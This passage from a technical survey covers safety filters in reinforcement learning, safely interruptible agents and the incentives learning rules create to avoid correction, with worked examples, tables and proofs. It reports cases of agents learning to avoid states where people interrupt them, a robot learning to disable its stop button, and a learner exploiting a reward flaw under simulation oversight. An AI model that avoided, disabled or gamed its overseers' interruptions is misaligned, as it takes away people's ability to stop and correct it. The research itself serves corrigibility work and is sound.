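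On a pendulum task, agents succeeded every time with the corrector on or off, and with or without a penalty. The reward already favours keeping the pendulum upright with little effort, well inside the 1-radian limit, so the learner has little to gain from proposing unsafe actions. Docking is more like the capped-speed case, because the spacecraft earns reward for closing the distance and can rely on the corrector to brake.

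The type of corrector also affected how well agents worked alone. They did best after training with one that checks a precomputed safe set and hands over to a backup controller at the last moment. Filters that make the smallest possible change guided agents to success earlier, but the agents then needed more training to reach a high return. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because these filters restrict exploration more, so the agents see less varied data. Agents that trained with no corrector and were penalized for each violation were consistently among the best when tested alone. Designers can only use this approach if they can accept violations during training, for instance in a simulator.

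### How large a penalty it takes

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) varied the penalty over a much wider range. A simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight and earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the path, up to 250 in total. The filter planned 20 steps ahead and changed each proposed action as little as it could. The allowed region was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that tracked the path perfectly would break the limits.

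Five PPO learners were trained per setting. The filtered learners also started every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe, and received a penalty proportional to the squared correction.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
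| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The learner that did best with the filter lost 85% of its return without it. A weight of 10 prevented that loss on average and lowered the return with the filter on by only 3.4 points. However, returns without the filter varied widely at this weight, with a standard deviation of 50.

Every version violated the limits once the filter was off, including those with a high return. Heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter, even from a penalised learner. They don't regard dependence on the filter as a problem if it stays on.

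Their measurements suggest that it can still have a drawback. A controller that keeps pushing against a limit while the filter keeps stopping it moves jerkily, which is called chattering. With the filter on, their measure of how abruptly the motor commands changed fell from 9.4 at a weight of 0.1 to 3.0 at a weight of 100. On a real drone, it fell from 235 to 154 as the weight rose from 0.1 to 10, but the researchers didn't test removing the filter there.

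### Charging for violations that didn't happen

The size of a correction is a rough guide to danger. Near a staircase, cutting a robot's speed by 0.1 might prevent a fall, while a cut of 1.0 in an open hall might only preserve a comfortable margin. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, therefore charge the learner for what its proposal would have done. Their method, S-3PO, uses a safety index $\phi$, a number that rises with danger and is at most zero in safe states. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $u$ is the executed action, the *imaginary cost* of a proposal is

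$$\Delta\phi = \phi\big(f(s,a)\big) - \phi\big(f(s,u)\big).$$

A simulator computes the first term without the robot acting on the proposal. S-3PO then treats safety as a constraint on training instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. It looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose largest imaginary cost per episode averages no more than zero.

The designers prove that, from a safe starting state, an episode has no imaginary cost with the filter on if and only if the same policy stays safe with the filter off. If the cost is never positive, the filter never intervened, so removing it leaves every action and state unchanged. The proof assumes an exact simulator and a world without randomness. It also requires zero cost throughout the episode, but the algorithm controls only an average. A single unsafe proposal could put the unfiltered robot on a path it never encountered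 in training.

S-3PO and a learner with the same filter but no imaginary cost were trained on nine navigation tasks, with two seeds each, and then tested without the filter. S-3PO had a lower violation cost on six tasks and a higher one on one, and neither learner had any on the other two. S-3PO's return was lower on eight of the nine. On the task with eight pillars, S-3PO had a violation cost of 0.01 per episode and a return of 2.03, compared with 0.69 and 2.62 for the other learner. During training, the filter intervened on 2% of S-3PO's steps and 35% of the other learner's.

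The method barely helped a two-legged walker. The violation cost was 0.34 per episode, compared with 0.35 for the other learner, and the filter intervened just as often. The walker also had violations with the filter on, so the filter was a poor guide to safety there.

### Taking away a mask

Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask from learners that had trained with it in the harvesting game. With the mask, the average return was 40 on every map. Without it, the return fell to 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next, and about 17 on the two largest. On the third map, learners tried to command a non-existent unit about 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps.

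On the three larger maps, these learners still did far better than those trained with penalties instead of a mask. An invalid move in this game probably just wastes a turn, so the learner can try again, but a robot that drives too fast near a patient can't.

Zabounidis and colleagues report a larger drop in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. A learner trained with the true mask scored 45.6 with it and $-0.9$ with a mask from an untrained predictor. The second score mostly reflects the bad mask, so it doesn't show how the learner would do with no mask. The network's unmasked output is better evidence of dependence. It gave the "descend" action a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in places with no staircase, where only the mask blocked it.

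As a remedy, the researchers use the true mask, while it is still available, to train the network to predict which actions are valid. The training penalizes mistakes more heavily if they would change what the policy does. At deployment, the predictor replaces the mask. The learner then scored 43.2, about the same as the 43.9 of a learner that had never used a mask. With a simpler predictor that gave every action equal weight, it scored only 21.2. In effect, the learner still depends on correction, but the correction now comes from an approximate copy of the original corrector. The method needs correct validity labels during training, and the researchers expect noisy labels to make the predictor worse.

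### Keep the filter, or train the learner to manage alone

Researchers disagree about whether a learner's dependence on its filter is a defect. The guarantee that Oh and colleagues prove holds only while the filter stays on, and *Turning Safety into Competence* calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. The case for *FAITH* is that updates for return and safety conflict when one policy has to pursue both, whereas a separate filter lets the policy focus on the task.

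The opposing view is that a filter may not be available where the robot has to work. *CBF-RL* trains a humanoid with both a filter and a safety reward, then runs it without the filter. The paper argues that humanoids have limited computing power and little time for each decision, and that noisy sensors give a runtime filter inaccurate information about the robot's state. In its tests, a real Unitree G1 robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter, under commands that would have made an ordinary policy fail. These tests show that removing the filter can work on hardware, but successful runs give less assurance than a sound filter's guarantee. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a policy may come to rely on a filter used in training, and lists penalties and safety margins as ways to teach the policy to propose safe actions.

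Adding a filter only at deployment can be as disruptive as removing one. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, added filters to robot-arm policies trained on human demonstrations. The policies succeeded in 91% of simulated trials without a filter, but in only 4% with one that steered the arm away from a moving object, because it pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. With a filter that only braked along the planned path, the success rate was 69–72%. The policies didn't observe velocity, so their inputs stayed similar to those in the demonstrations when the arm slowed. A designer who plans to keep a filter should therefore train with it, or choose one whose corrections leave the learner in situations its training covered.

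A permanent filter makes most sense when it can run fast enough on the deployed machine, has the same information there as in training, and offers a guarantee that the learner can't match. It also suits tasks where the best behaviour lies at the safety limit, because a learner trained to be safe alone may have to keep a margin that worsens its performance. Learning to act safely without the corrector matters more when the corrector is a person who supervises only the training, or when it relies on a simulator or on exact positions that the real robot can't measure.

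Even a permanent filter can fail briefly. If the filter in the eight-pillar task failed on one random step in every thousand, then over 100,000 steps it would miss about 35 proposals that needed correction from the dependent learner and about 2 from the S-3PO learner. A designer can also train the learner not to depend on the filter and still leave the filter on. In the drone experiment, doing this with a penalty weight of 10 reduced the return by less than 2%.

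## Learners that ignore interruptions

A learner that trains with its filter in place adapts to the filter, which is usually what the designer wants. But the warehouse robot that people shut down when it rains should not adapt to the shutdowns. Orseau and Armstrong give the robot a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors, 1 for bringing in a box from outside, and 0 when a shutdown cuts the trip short. If it rains half the time, an attempt to bring in a box averages 0.5, less than the reward for sorting. They assume the reward function is correct, so the robot should still prefer to go outside.

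### An interruption as a change of policy

If a shutdown is an event in the world, any learner that estimates its returns accurately will count it against going outside. Orseau and Armstrong therefore model the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. An *initiation function* $I(s)$, between 0 and 1, determines when to call for an interruption, for example when the robot is about to drive off a cliff or an operator sends a signal. An *interruption policy* $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ then picks the actions, such as backing away or stopping. The last ingredient is a probability $\beta_t$ that the robot complies with the call at time $t$. Together they turn the learner's *base policy* $\pi$ into an interruptible one:

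$$\mathrm{INT}(\pi)(a\mid s) = \beta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \big(1-\beta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

In the training data, the robot now appears to have decided to do something else for a while. Each action has the same consequences as before, so carrying a box still earns 1 and standing still earns nothing. Only the frequency of each action changes. This helps because *off-policy* algorithms can learn the value of one policy while following another, whereas *on-policy* algorithms learn the value of the policy they follow, including any interruptions.

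The trick works only if the operator interrupts the robot by overriding its actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduces a set of small test environments, notes that the result for off-policy algorithms applies when the operator overrides the agent's action rather than forces it to stay in the same state.

### The definition

Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to time $t$, including the interruptions. Let $V^*(h_t)$ be the best return available from that point and $V^\pi(h_t)$ the return of the base policy, both calculated as if no further interruption will occur. The base policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence $\beta_t$ rising to 1 for which, with probability 1,

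$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*(h_t)-V^\pi(h_t)\big]=0.$$

A weaker version requires only that the gap, averaged over all steps so far, shrinks to zero.

This applies only in the limit, so interruptions may bias the learner for a long time before the bias fades. The definition also doesn't account for how much reward the learner gets while the interruptions continue. A safely interruptible warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain and losing reward to the shutdowns.

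### Two states, two actions

Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to prove that the policy that earns the most under interruptions isn't always safely interruptible. The discount factor is 0.5. In state $s_1$, action $b$ earns 0.9 and stays in $s_1$, while action $a$ earns 1 and leads to $s_2$. In $s_2$, action $a$ earns 1, but an interruption there forces action $b$, which earns 0. To get exact figures, we can assume that $a$ keeps the agent in $s_2$ and $b$ returns it to $s_1$.

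Without interruptions, always choosing $a$ earns 1 per step, for a return of $1/(1-0.5)=2$. Choosing $b$ once and $a$ from then on gives $0.9+0.5\times2=1.9$, so $a$ is better.

Now suppose that every visit to $s_2$ triggers a call and the agent complies half the time. An agent that always chooses $b$ in $s_1$ never meets an interruption and earns $0.9/(1-0.5)=1.8$. If $x$ is the value of being in $s_2$, then

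$$x = 0.5\,(1+0.5x)+0.5\,(0+0.5\times1.8),$$

which gives $x\approx1.27$. Choosing $a$ in $s_1$ is therefore worth $1+0.5x\approx1.63$, and the agent prefers $b$. The exact number depends on where the actions in $s_2$ lead, but always choosing $a$ can't be worth more than 1.75, because the second step earns 0.5 on average and later steps at most 1 each.

The agent has learned to avoid the state where people interrupt it. If the interruptions stopped, its policy would earn 1.8 instead of the 2 available, and this shortfall is permanent.

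Moving the interruption from the environment into the policy doesn't change this preference. On the environment side, the agent learns by trial that proposing $a$ in $s_2$ often earns nothing, and its critic arrives at the figures above. On the policy side, the designer gives the agent the formula for $\mathrm{INT}(\pi)$ and differentiates the return through it. If the agent chooses $a$ in $s_1$ with probability $p$, and in $s_2$ whenever it is free to, the return from $s_1$ and its slope are

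$$J(p)=\frac{27+13p}{15+10p}, \qquad J'(p)=-\frac{3}{(3+2p)^2}.$$

The return falls from 1.8 at $p=0$ to 1.6 at $p=1$. Its derivative is negative at every $p$, so training lowers $p$ to zero. The derivative is exact, but the return includes the interruptions.

To prefer $a$ again, the learner has to value $s_2$ as though the agent will act freely there. If its critic does this, $s_2$ is worth 2, so choosing $a$ in $s_1$ is again worth 2, compared with 1.9 for $b$.

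### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

A small change to a learning algorithm can be enough to make it ignore interruptions. Consider three simple algorithms that each keep a table of values $q(s,a)$ and, after every step, move the entry for the action just taken towards a target. They differ only in which next action they use to compute the target.

| Algorithm | Target | Next action |
|---|---|---|
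| Q-learning | $r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')$ | The one the table rates highest |
| Sarsa | $r+\gamma\,q(s',a_{t+1})$ | The one the agent actually takes, forced or not |
| Safe Sarsa | $r+\gamma\,q(s',a')$ | One drawn from the base policy, for the update only |

Suppose the table already holds the correct uninterrupted values, which are 2 for $a$ in $s_2$ and 1 for $b$ in $s_2$. The agent takes $a$ in $s_1$ and arrives in $s_2$, where an interruption forces $b$. Q-learning's target for the first step is $1+0.5\times2=2$, so nothing changes. Sarsa's target is $1+0.5\times1=1.5$ with the interruption and 2 without it, so the average is 1.75. This is below the 1.9 for $b$ in $s_1$, so Sarsa starts choosing $b$ there, and its values drift down to 1.63 for $a$ and 1.8 for $b$. Safe Sarsa's target is 2 unless it draws an exploratory action, which becomes rarer as training goes on.

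These three algorithms all keep the interrupted step. When an interruption forces $b$ in $s_2$, they correctly learn that $b$ earns nothing there, provided the log records the executed action.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible under suitable conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) compares this with a textbook example in which an agent walks along a cliff while still taking some random steps. Q-learning walks close to the edge because it values the path as if it won't take any random steps. Sarsa takes those steps into account and stays farther away. If we replace the cliff with a zone where people interrupt the agent, Sarsa avoids the zone and Q-learning doesn't.

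### Why the agent can't always comply at first

An agent that always complies in $s_2$ never tries $a$ there. If Q-learning starts with a table of zeros, the $s_2$ entry for $a$ stays at 0, the entry for $b$ settles at $0.5\times1.8=0.9$, and choosing $a$ in $s_1$ looks worth only 1.45. The agent ends up choosing $b$ in $s_1$ after all, because it has no data on what it could do in $s_2$ without interruption.

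This is why $\beta_t$ has to start below 1. $\beta_t$ describes how the agent responds to the button, not how often a person presses it, so the button must sometimes fail early in training. In one schedule that works, on the $n$th visit to a state, the agent explores at random with probability $c/\sqrt n$ and ignores a button press with probability $c'/\sqrt n$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. With $m$ actions, the chance of trying any particular one on that visit is at least $cc'/(mn)$. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is infinite, which guarantees that the agent keeps trying every action. If both probabilities shrank like $1/n$, their product would shrink like $1/n^2$, which has a finite sum, and the guarantee would fail.

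With $c'=1$, the agent complies with 90% of interruptions after 100 visits to a state and 99% after 10,000. Another permitted schedule ignores interruptions with probability $c'/\log t$, where $t$ counts all steps. With $c'=1$, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, which is far too many for an emergency stop. Lowering $c'$ to 0.01 cuts this to 0.07%, but the agent then gets a hundredth of the uninterrupted experience in the states where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether compliance can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

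Möhn ran an informal test without these conditions. Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa, each learned to balance a pole on a cart, and Möhn ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. The average position shifted left with both algorithms, from $-0.06$ to $-0.12$ for Sarsa(λ) and from $-0.07$ to $-0.16$ for Q-learning. One would expect a leftward shift if they had learned to avoid the limit, but the standard deviations were around 0.4, and the test raised more questions for Möhn than it answered. It also doesn't bear on the theorem, because ending an episode doesn't override an action.

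### What the theorems require

The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa apply to worlds with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and to agents that observe the state fully. For much wider settings, Orseau and Armstrong use an idealised agent that no computer could run. It acts on the first model in a fixed list that fits its experience so far, and occasionally explores at random for a stretch. With small modifications, this agent meets the weaker version of the definition in every deterministic computable world. They offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a sufficiently capable agent must resist being shut down. The example doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such an agent.

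More basically, the reward function must be correct. If the hospital robot's reward doesn't account for frightening people, staff may stop the robot because it frightens people. A robot that ignores interruptions learns nothing from them, so it keeps frightening people whenever nobody stops it.

Åslund and colleagues question the assumption that people can interrupt the agent wherever it matters. In their example, one state allows interruption and another doesn't, and an attacker makes the second look like the first. An agent that always takes the apparently best action gets stuck in the second state and keeps losing reward. An occasional random action would free it, so they argue that exploration shouldn't fade to zero, even though the agent will then sometimes depart from its best policy. They would still rule out disastrous random actions, such as driving off a cliff.

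Scheduled interruptions require nearly the opposite behaviour. If the robot shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, its owner wants it to finish its delivery or put down its load beforehand. A learner that acts as if no interruption is coming will start a delivery at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

### Interruptions and policy search

Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO, can easily be made safely interruptible. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) use the same interruption operator with PPO to train a simulated drone. While a supervisor steers, the policy keeps proposing actions, but the drone doesn't execute them. The update sets the advantage of these proposals to zero, so the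 policy isn't rewarded or penalized for what the supervisor did. The critic still trains on the full returns, including interruptions.

This masking doesn't remove the incentive to avoid interruption. In the two-state example, suppose the agent chooses $a$ in $s_1$ half the time. A critic whose value estimates include the effect of interruptions values $s_1$ at 1.675 and $s_2$ at 1.225. The advantage of $a$ is then $1+0.5\times1.225-1.675\approx-0.06$, and that of $b$ is about $+0.06$. No interruption happens in $s_1$, so the mask doesn't apply there and training moves the agent towards $b$. To prevent this, the critic would have to estimate the value of uninterrupted futures, as Safe Sarsa does. The drone had little chance to learn avoidance, though, because its training interruptions came at random times regardless of where it flew.

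Conrad and colleagues instead wanted to know whether the drone flies well once it regains control. The drone has to reach a destination among ten moving aircraft using patchy sensor data, so its network keeps a memory of its observations. During an interruption, that memory fills with the results of somebody else's manoeuvres. Orseau and Armstrong's definition covers this situation in principle, because it requires good decisions after histories that contain interruptions. Their proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent needs only the current state to decide well.

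The researchers flew each scenario twice, with and without an interruption. In 23% of the pairs, the interrupted drone failed its mission while the uninterrupted one succeeded, and in 15%, only the interrupted drone collided after regaining control. The researchers then put an interrupted drone's memory into an uninterrupted drone in mid-flight to separate the effect of memory from that of position. Collisions rose by 4.6%, so altered memory does harm by itself. Wiping the memory when control returned made things worse, because it also erased useful information about the traffic.

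Giving the network information about the interruption helped. Three redesigned networks received the policy's last proposal and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. Their collision figures were 4–6% and their failure figures 7–14%. The standard network had also trained with interruptions, so that training alone wasn't enough. In a smaller test with one human operator and 40 interrupted flights per network, the failure figure was about 65% for the standard network and 21–25% for the redesigned ones. A learner may therefore need information about past interruptions to act well after them, even if it shouldn't take future ones into account when choosing where to go.

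### Deleting the interrupted episodes

A simpler idea is to throw away every episode that contains an interruption and train on the rest. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a counterexample. Action $b$ gives a reward of 1/2. Action $a$ is a gamble worth 1/3 on average, so $b$ is better. But whenever the gamble turns out badly, a person interrupts, so the episode is deleted. The remaining data contain only the gamble's good outcomes, worth 2/3, which makes $a$ look better than $b$.

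The learner has come to prefer the action that causes the interruptions, so it hasn't ignored them. More data won't correct this bias, which can persist even if interruptions are slightly less than certain.

Deleting data from interrupted actions can bias what a learner learns, because whether the data is deleted depends on how the action turned out. Judging a surgeon only by the patients who never needed a second operation would create a similar bias. Deletion is safe under some conditions, which matter when several learners share an environment.

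### Several learners

In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Adam doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is very close, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, because the penalty for closeness is smaller than the loss from being slowed down. Adam then can't brake even when snow makes it necessary.

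Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm doesn't solve this. Bob's car still learns from Adam's braking, because it treats the braking as an event in the world rather than a change in its own policy.

The original definition doesn't carry over either, because it compares the learner with an optimal policy, and what is optimal for one car depends on what the other does. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which has two conditions. The learners must keep trying every action in every state, and the probability of each possible update, given the current values, state and action, must not depend on how often people interrupt.

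Learners meet this condition with an update rule such as Q-learning's if they observe everyone's actions and rate whole combinations of actions. Each learner then knows whether the front car braked, and a given combination has the same result no matter who chose it. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of learners, and ten learners with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations per state.

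Learners that rate only their own actions fail to ignore interruptions even in a simple game. Two players each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first player to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. Suppose the second player already prefers 1 and explores with probability $\varepsilon$. When the first player chooses 0, its chance of a reward is $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is again the probability of complying. What the first player learns about its own action therefore depends on how often the second player complies with interruptions.

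The proposed remedy is to signal to every learner whether any learner was interrupted on a given step, so that they can all drop that step from their data. This avoids the bias from deleted episodes because the decision to interrupt comes before the world responds, so it can't depend on whether the outcome was good or bad. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the remaining steps have the same statistics as steps in a world without interruptions.

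The method can waste a lot of data. If each of ten learners is interrupted independently on 10% of steps, it discards about 65% of all steps. A reviewer for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, called the pruning "overly strong" and asked for experiments, which the paper lacks. The guarantee also covers only individual updates. Interruptions can still push the learners into some states more often than others, and where several stable outcomes are possible, this may determine which one they reach.

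### Continuing the task in a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) keep the learning rule and change the data. Pressing the stop button switches the robot's sensors and motors to a simulation in which the task continues. The operator can then move the physical robot while the learner keeps collecting simulated reward.

The test used Q-learning on a small grid. In each trial of 1,000 steps, the robot earned 10 points for every step in a work cell and lost 1 point for every step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed a button that put the robot under remote control and moved it away from its work. The robot could disable the button by going to it.

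| Setup | Reward per trial | Disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions with simulation | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, but immediate return to the real world | 9,758 | No |

The robot lost only 22 points by disabling the button, equal to two steps away from work, while a robot that didn't resist the interruptions lost more than 4,300 to them. The score of 9,967 with the simulation includes simulated reward. The physical robot spent 263 steps away from its work, so its real reward would have been closer to 7,100.

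Q-learning disabled the button even though Orseau and Armstrong prove that the algorithm is safely interruptible. This is probably because the remote control moved the robot without the moves counting as the robot's own actions. Q-learning would then have taken the interruption into account like any other event in the world.

If the learner resumes control in the real world far from its work, it loses reward on the way back and could link that loss to the button. Riedl and Harrison therefore run two copies of the learner for a while. One drives the physical robot back without learning, while the other keeps learning in the simulation. They merge only when the physical robot reaches a state with the highest reward seen so far. When the researchers moved the button one cell and removed the penalty for being away from work, the robot learned to disable the button unless they used this step.

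Safe Sarsa gets a similar effect by changing one term in its target. Riedl and Harrison's simulation avoids the need for a compliance schedule, which they consider a practical weakness of the earlier method, but the simulation has to match reality closely. If the task is harder in the simulation, the learner has a reason to avoid the button, and if it is easier, a reason to seek it. They have no proof that the method always works, and they acknowledge that it offers no guarantee against a system that can inspect and modify its own circuitry or code.

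### What people now mean by interruptible

Two recent papers on language-model agents use the word differently. Like Conrad and colleagues' drone study, they examine how well a trained system copes with an interruption, not whether training gives it a reason to avoid one. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests whether web-browsing agents cope when a user adds to, revises or withdraws a request midway. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupts models or gives them new information while they are reasoning, and finds that the models sometimes produce wrong answers with high confidence.

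The policy document *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. This removes the agent's means of resisting interruption, whereas Orseau and Armstrong try to remove its motive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, placed their work within a larger aim called corrigibility. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes a corrigible agent as one that helps its operators maintain, improve or replace it, and indifference to interruptions as one part of corrigibility.

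Some researchers want learners to avoid interruptions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) considers robots with no known reward function, whose main evidence of what a person wants is that person's emergency stops. How much the stops reveal depends on when the person uses them. If the person stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops, but if the person stops only one kind of mistake, many useless policies avoid them too. In one simulation, the supervisor stopped a lander that descended too fast near the ground. The lander trained with RLIF, a method that trains only to avoid interventions, learned to stay away from the ground.

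Their own method, RIFT, starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, for instance from human demonstrations. It penalises both interventions and departures from $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's, and $\omega$ sets the balance between the two. The lander trained this way landed successfully. The warehouse robot's designers had a correct reward and didn't want the robot to learn from the shutdowns. But a lander that ignored the stops would have had nothing to learn from, because its designers had no reward to give it.

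## Which learning rules give a reason to avoid correction

Q-learning ignores interruptions and ordinary Sarsa learns to avoid them, although the two algorithms differ in only one term. According to Langlois and Everitt, such differences arise for corrections in general because a learner's response depends on the equation it is trained to satisfy, and some standard equations do not include the corrector.

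### Chosen and executed policies

In an ordinary MDP, whatever action the policy picks takes effect. Langlois and Everitt add a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process* (MAMDP). The learner chooses $\pi$, which they call the virtual policy, but the world runs the executed or *empirical* policy

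$$\dot\pi(a\mid s) = \mathcal{P}_A(a\mid\pi,s).$$

The safety filters described so far are a special case in which the correction depends only on what the policy does in the current state. The general form takes the whole policy as input, so it also covers supervisors who inspect the network and changes that no overseer makes, such as a damaged motor, exploration noise, or errors from compressing a network to fit a small chip. The formalism treats supervision and damage alike, although a designer may want a learner to ignore the supervisor and avoid the damage.

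### Reading incentives from a diagram

An *influence diagram* represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows, where each arrow means that one thing affects another. The MAMDP diagram has nodes for the correction rule $\mathcal{P}_A$, the policy, and the state, action and reward at each step. An arrow runs from the correction rule to every action, because the rule helps determine which action takes effect. Another runs from the rule to the policy, because training under different rules can produce different policies, even if the learner never sees the rule.

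A learner has reason to respond to the rule only if the rule affects the same reward in two ways, once through the policy (the *control path*) and once without going through it (the *information path*). The hospital robot's speed cap affects how fast it moves in the crowded corridor, and its policy affects whether it is in that corridor at all. Both affect the robot's progress through the corridor, so a policy that takes the cap into account can earn more reward.

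The two adversarial incentives differ in where the routes meet. In an adversarial policy incentive, they meet before the control path has passed through a state, so the policy can influence how the corrector treats the present action. In an adversarial state incentive, they meet at a state or later, so the policy can steer towards situations where corrections constrain it less. A diagram that *admits* an incentive shows only that the incentive is possible, and whether a given learner has it depends on the rewards.

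### Four objectives

The goal of reinforcement learning can be stated in several ways that all give the same best policies in an ordinary MDP. Langlois and Everitt show that, when a corrector is present, the best policies depend on how the goal is stated.

*Reward maximisation* looks for the policy with the highest expected return, taking the overseer's corrections into account. Evolution strategies do this by trying random variations of a whole policy, scoring each by its total reward, and shifting towards the better ones. A variation that earns more because the overseer treats it differently gets a higher score, so this objective allows both incentives.

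*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning. It requires

$$q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} q(s',a')\Big],$$

and the policy picks the action with the highest $q$. The correction rule appears nowhere in this equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without a corrector. The proof consists of little more than that observation. Neither incentive can arise.

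The *virtual policy value* objective replaces the maximum with the value of an action $a'$ that the chosen policy would pick in $s'$. This objective still leaves out the correction rule, so it also gives the learner neither incentive. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa computes its targets this way, and Langlois and Everitt call their version virtual Sarsa.

The *empirical policy value* objective uses the action that actually takes effect next, as ordinary Sarsa does:

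$$q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\dot\pi(s')}\big[q(s',a')\big].$$

Corrections now lower or raise the value of every later step, but the policy still picks the action with the highest $q$ as though that action will take effect. Such a learner plans around later corrections but ignores a correction to its current action, so it can have an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive.

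| Objective | Present action valued | Later actions valued | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | As corrected | As corrected | Possible | Possible |
| Bellman optimality | As chosen | As chosen | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | As chosen | As chosen | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | As chosen | As corrected | Possible | No |

The last objective sometimes has no solution. Suppose one action ends the episode with a reward of 2, a second ends it with −2, and a third earns 1 and returns to the same state. The corrector forces the second action, but only on a policy that is certain to choose the third. With a discount factor of 0.9, the third action is worth at least 2.8 to a policy that sometimes takes the first, so the learner should always choose the third. But once it does, the corrector forces the second action, so the third is worth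 only $1-0.9\times2=-0.8$ and the first, worth 2, is better. Langlois and Everitt don't work out which correction rules allow a solution.

They prove that the table-based versions of Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa reach the solution of their objective, where one exists, if they keep trying every action in every state. A corrector that blocks actions can stop them from trying every action. The results also show that Virtual Sarsa ignores corrections even though it is on-policy, so the common explanation that learners ignore corrections because they are off-policy does not cover every case.

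*Discovering Agents* (2022) questions whether such diagrams are a reliable guide to incentives, and cites this use of them among others. One of its examples is an actor-critic system, in which one network acts and another rates the actions. A plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system has no reason to influence the state of the world. The paper concludes that incentive analysis is trustworthy only if the rules governing everything other than the agent's decisions don't depend on one another or on the agent. A fixed filter meets this condition, but a person who tightens the rules after watching the learner doesn't. The objection affects the diagrams more than the four results, since the results follow from the equations.

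### An overseer who tests the learner in simulation

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment, Simulation-Oversight, in which the four objectives lead to visibly different behaviour. The learner first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real), and gets its choice 90% of the time. It can then complete the task as intended, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort.

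| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Whenever the learner reaches Real, a supervisor runs the learner's policy in Sim. If the policy chooses Exploit there, the supervisor forces the learner to abort in Real. Otherwise the learner acts freely. The correction in Real therefore depends on what the policy does in a state the learner isn't in. The intended behaviour is to pick Real and complete the task in either state, which earns 1.8 on average.

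Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, for 10 million steps per run. For each algorithm, all 100 runs ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs if exploration is ignored.

| Algorithm | First pick | In Sim | In Real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
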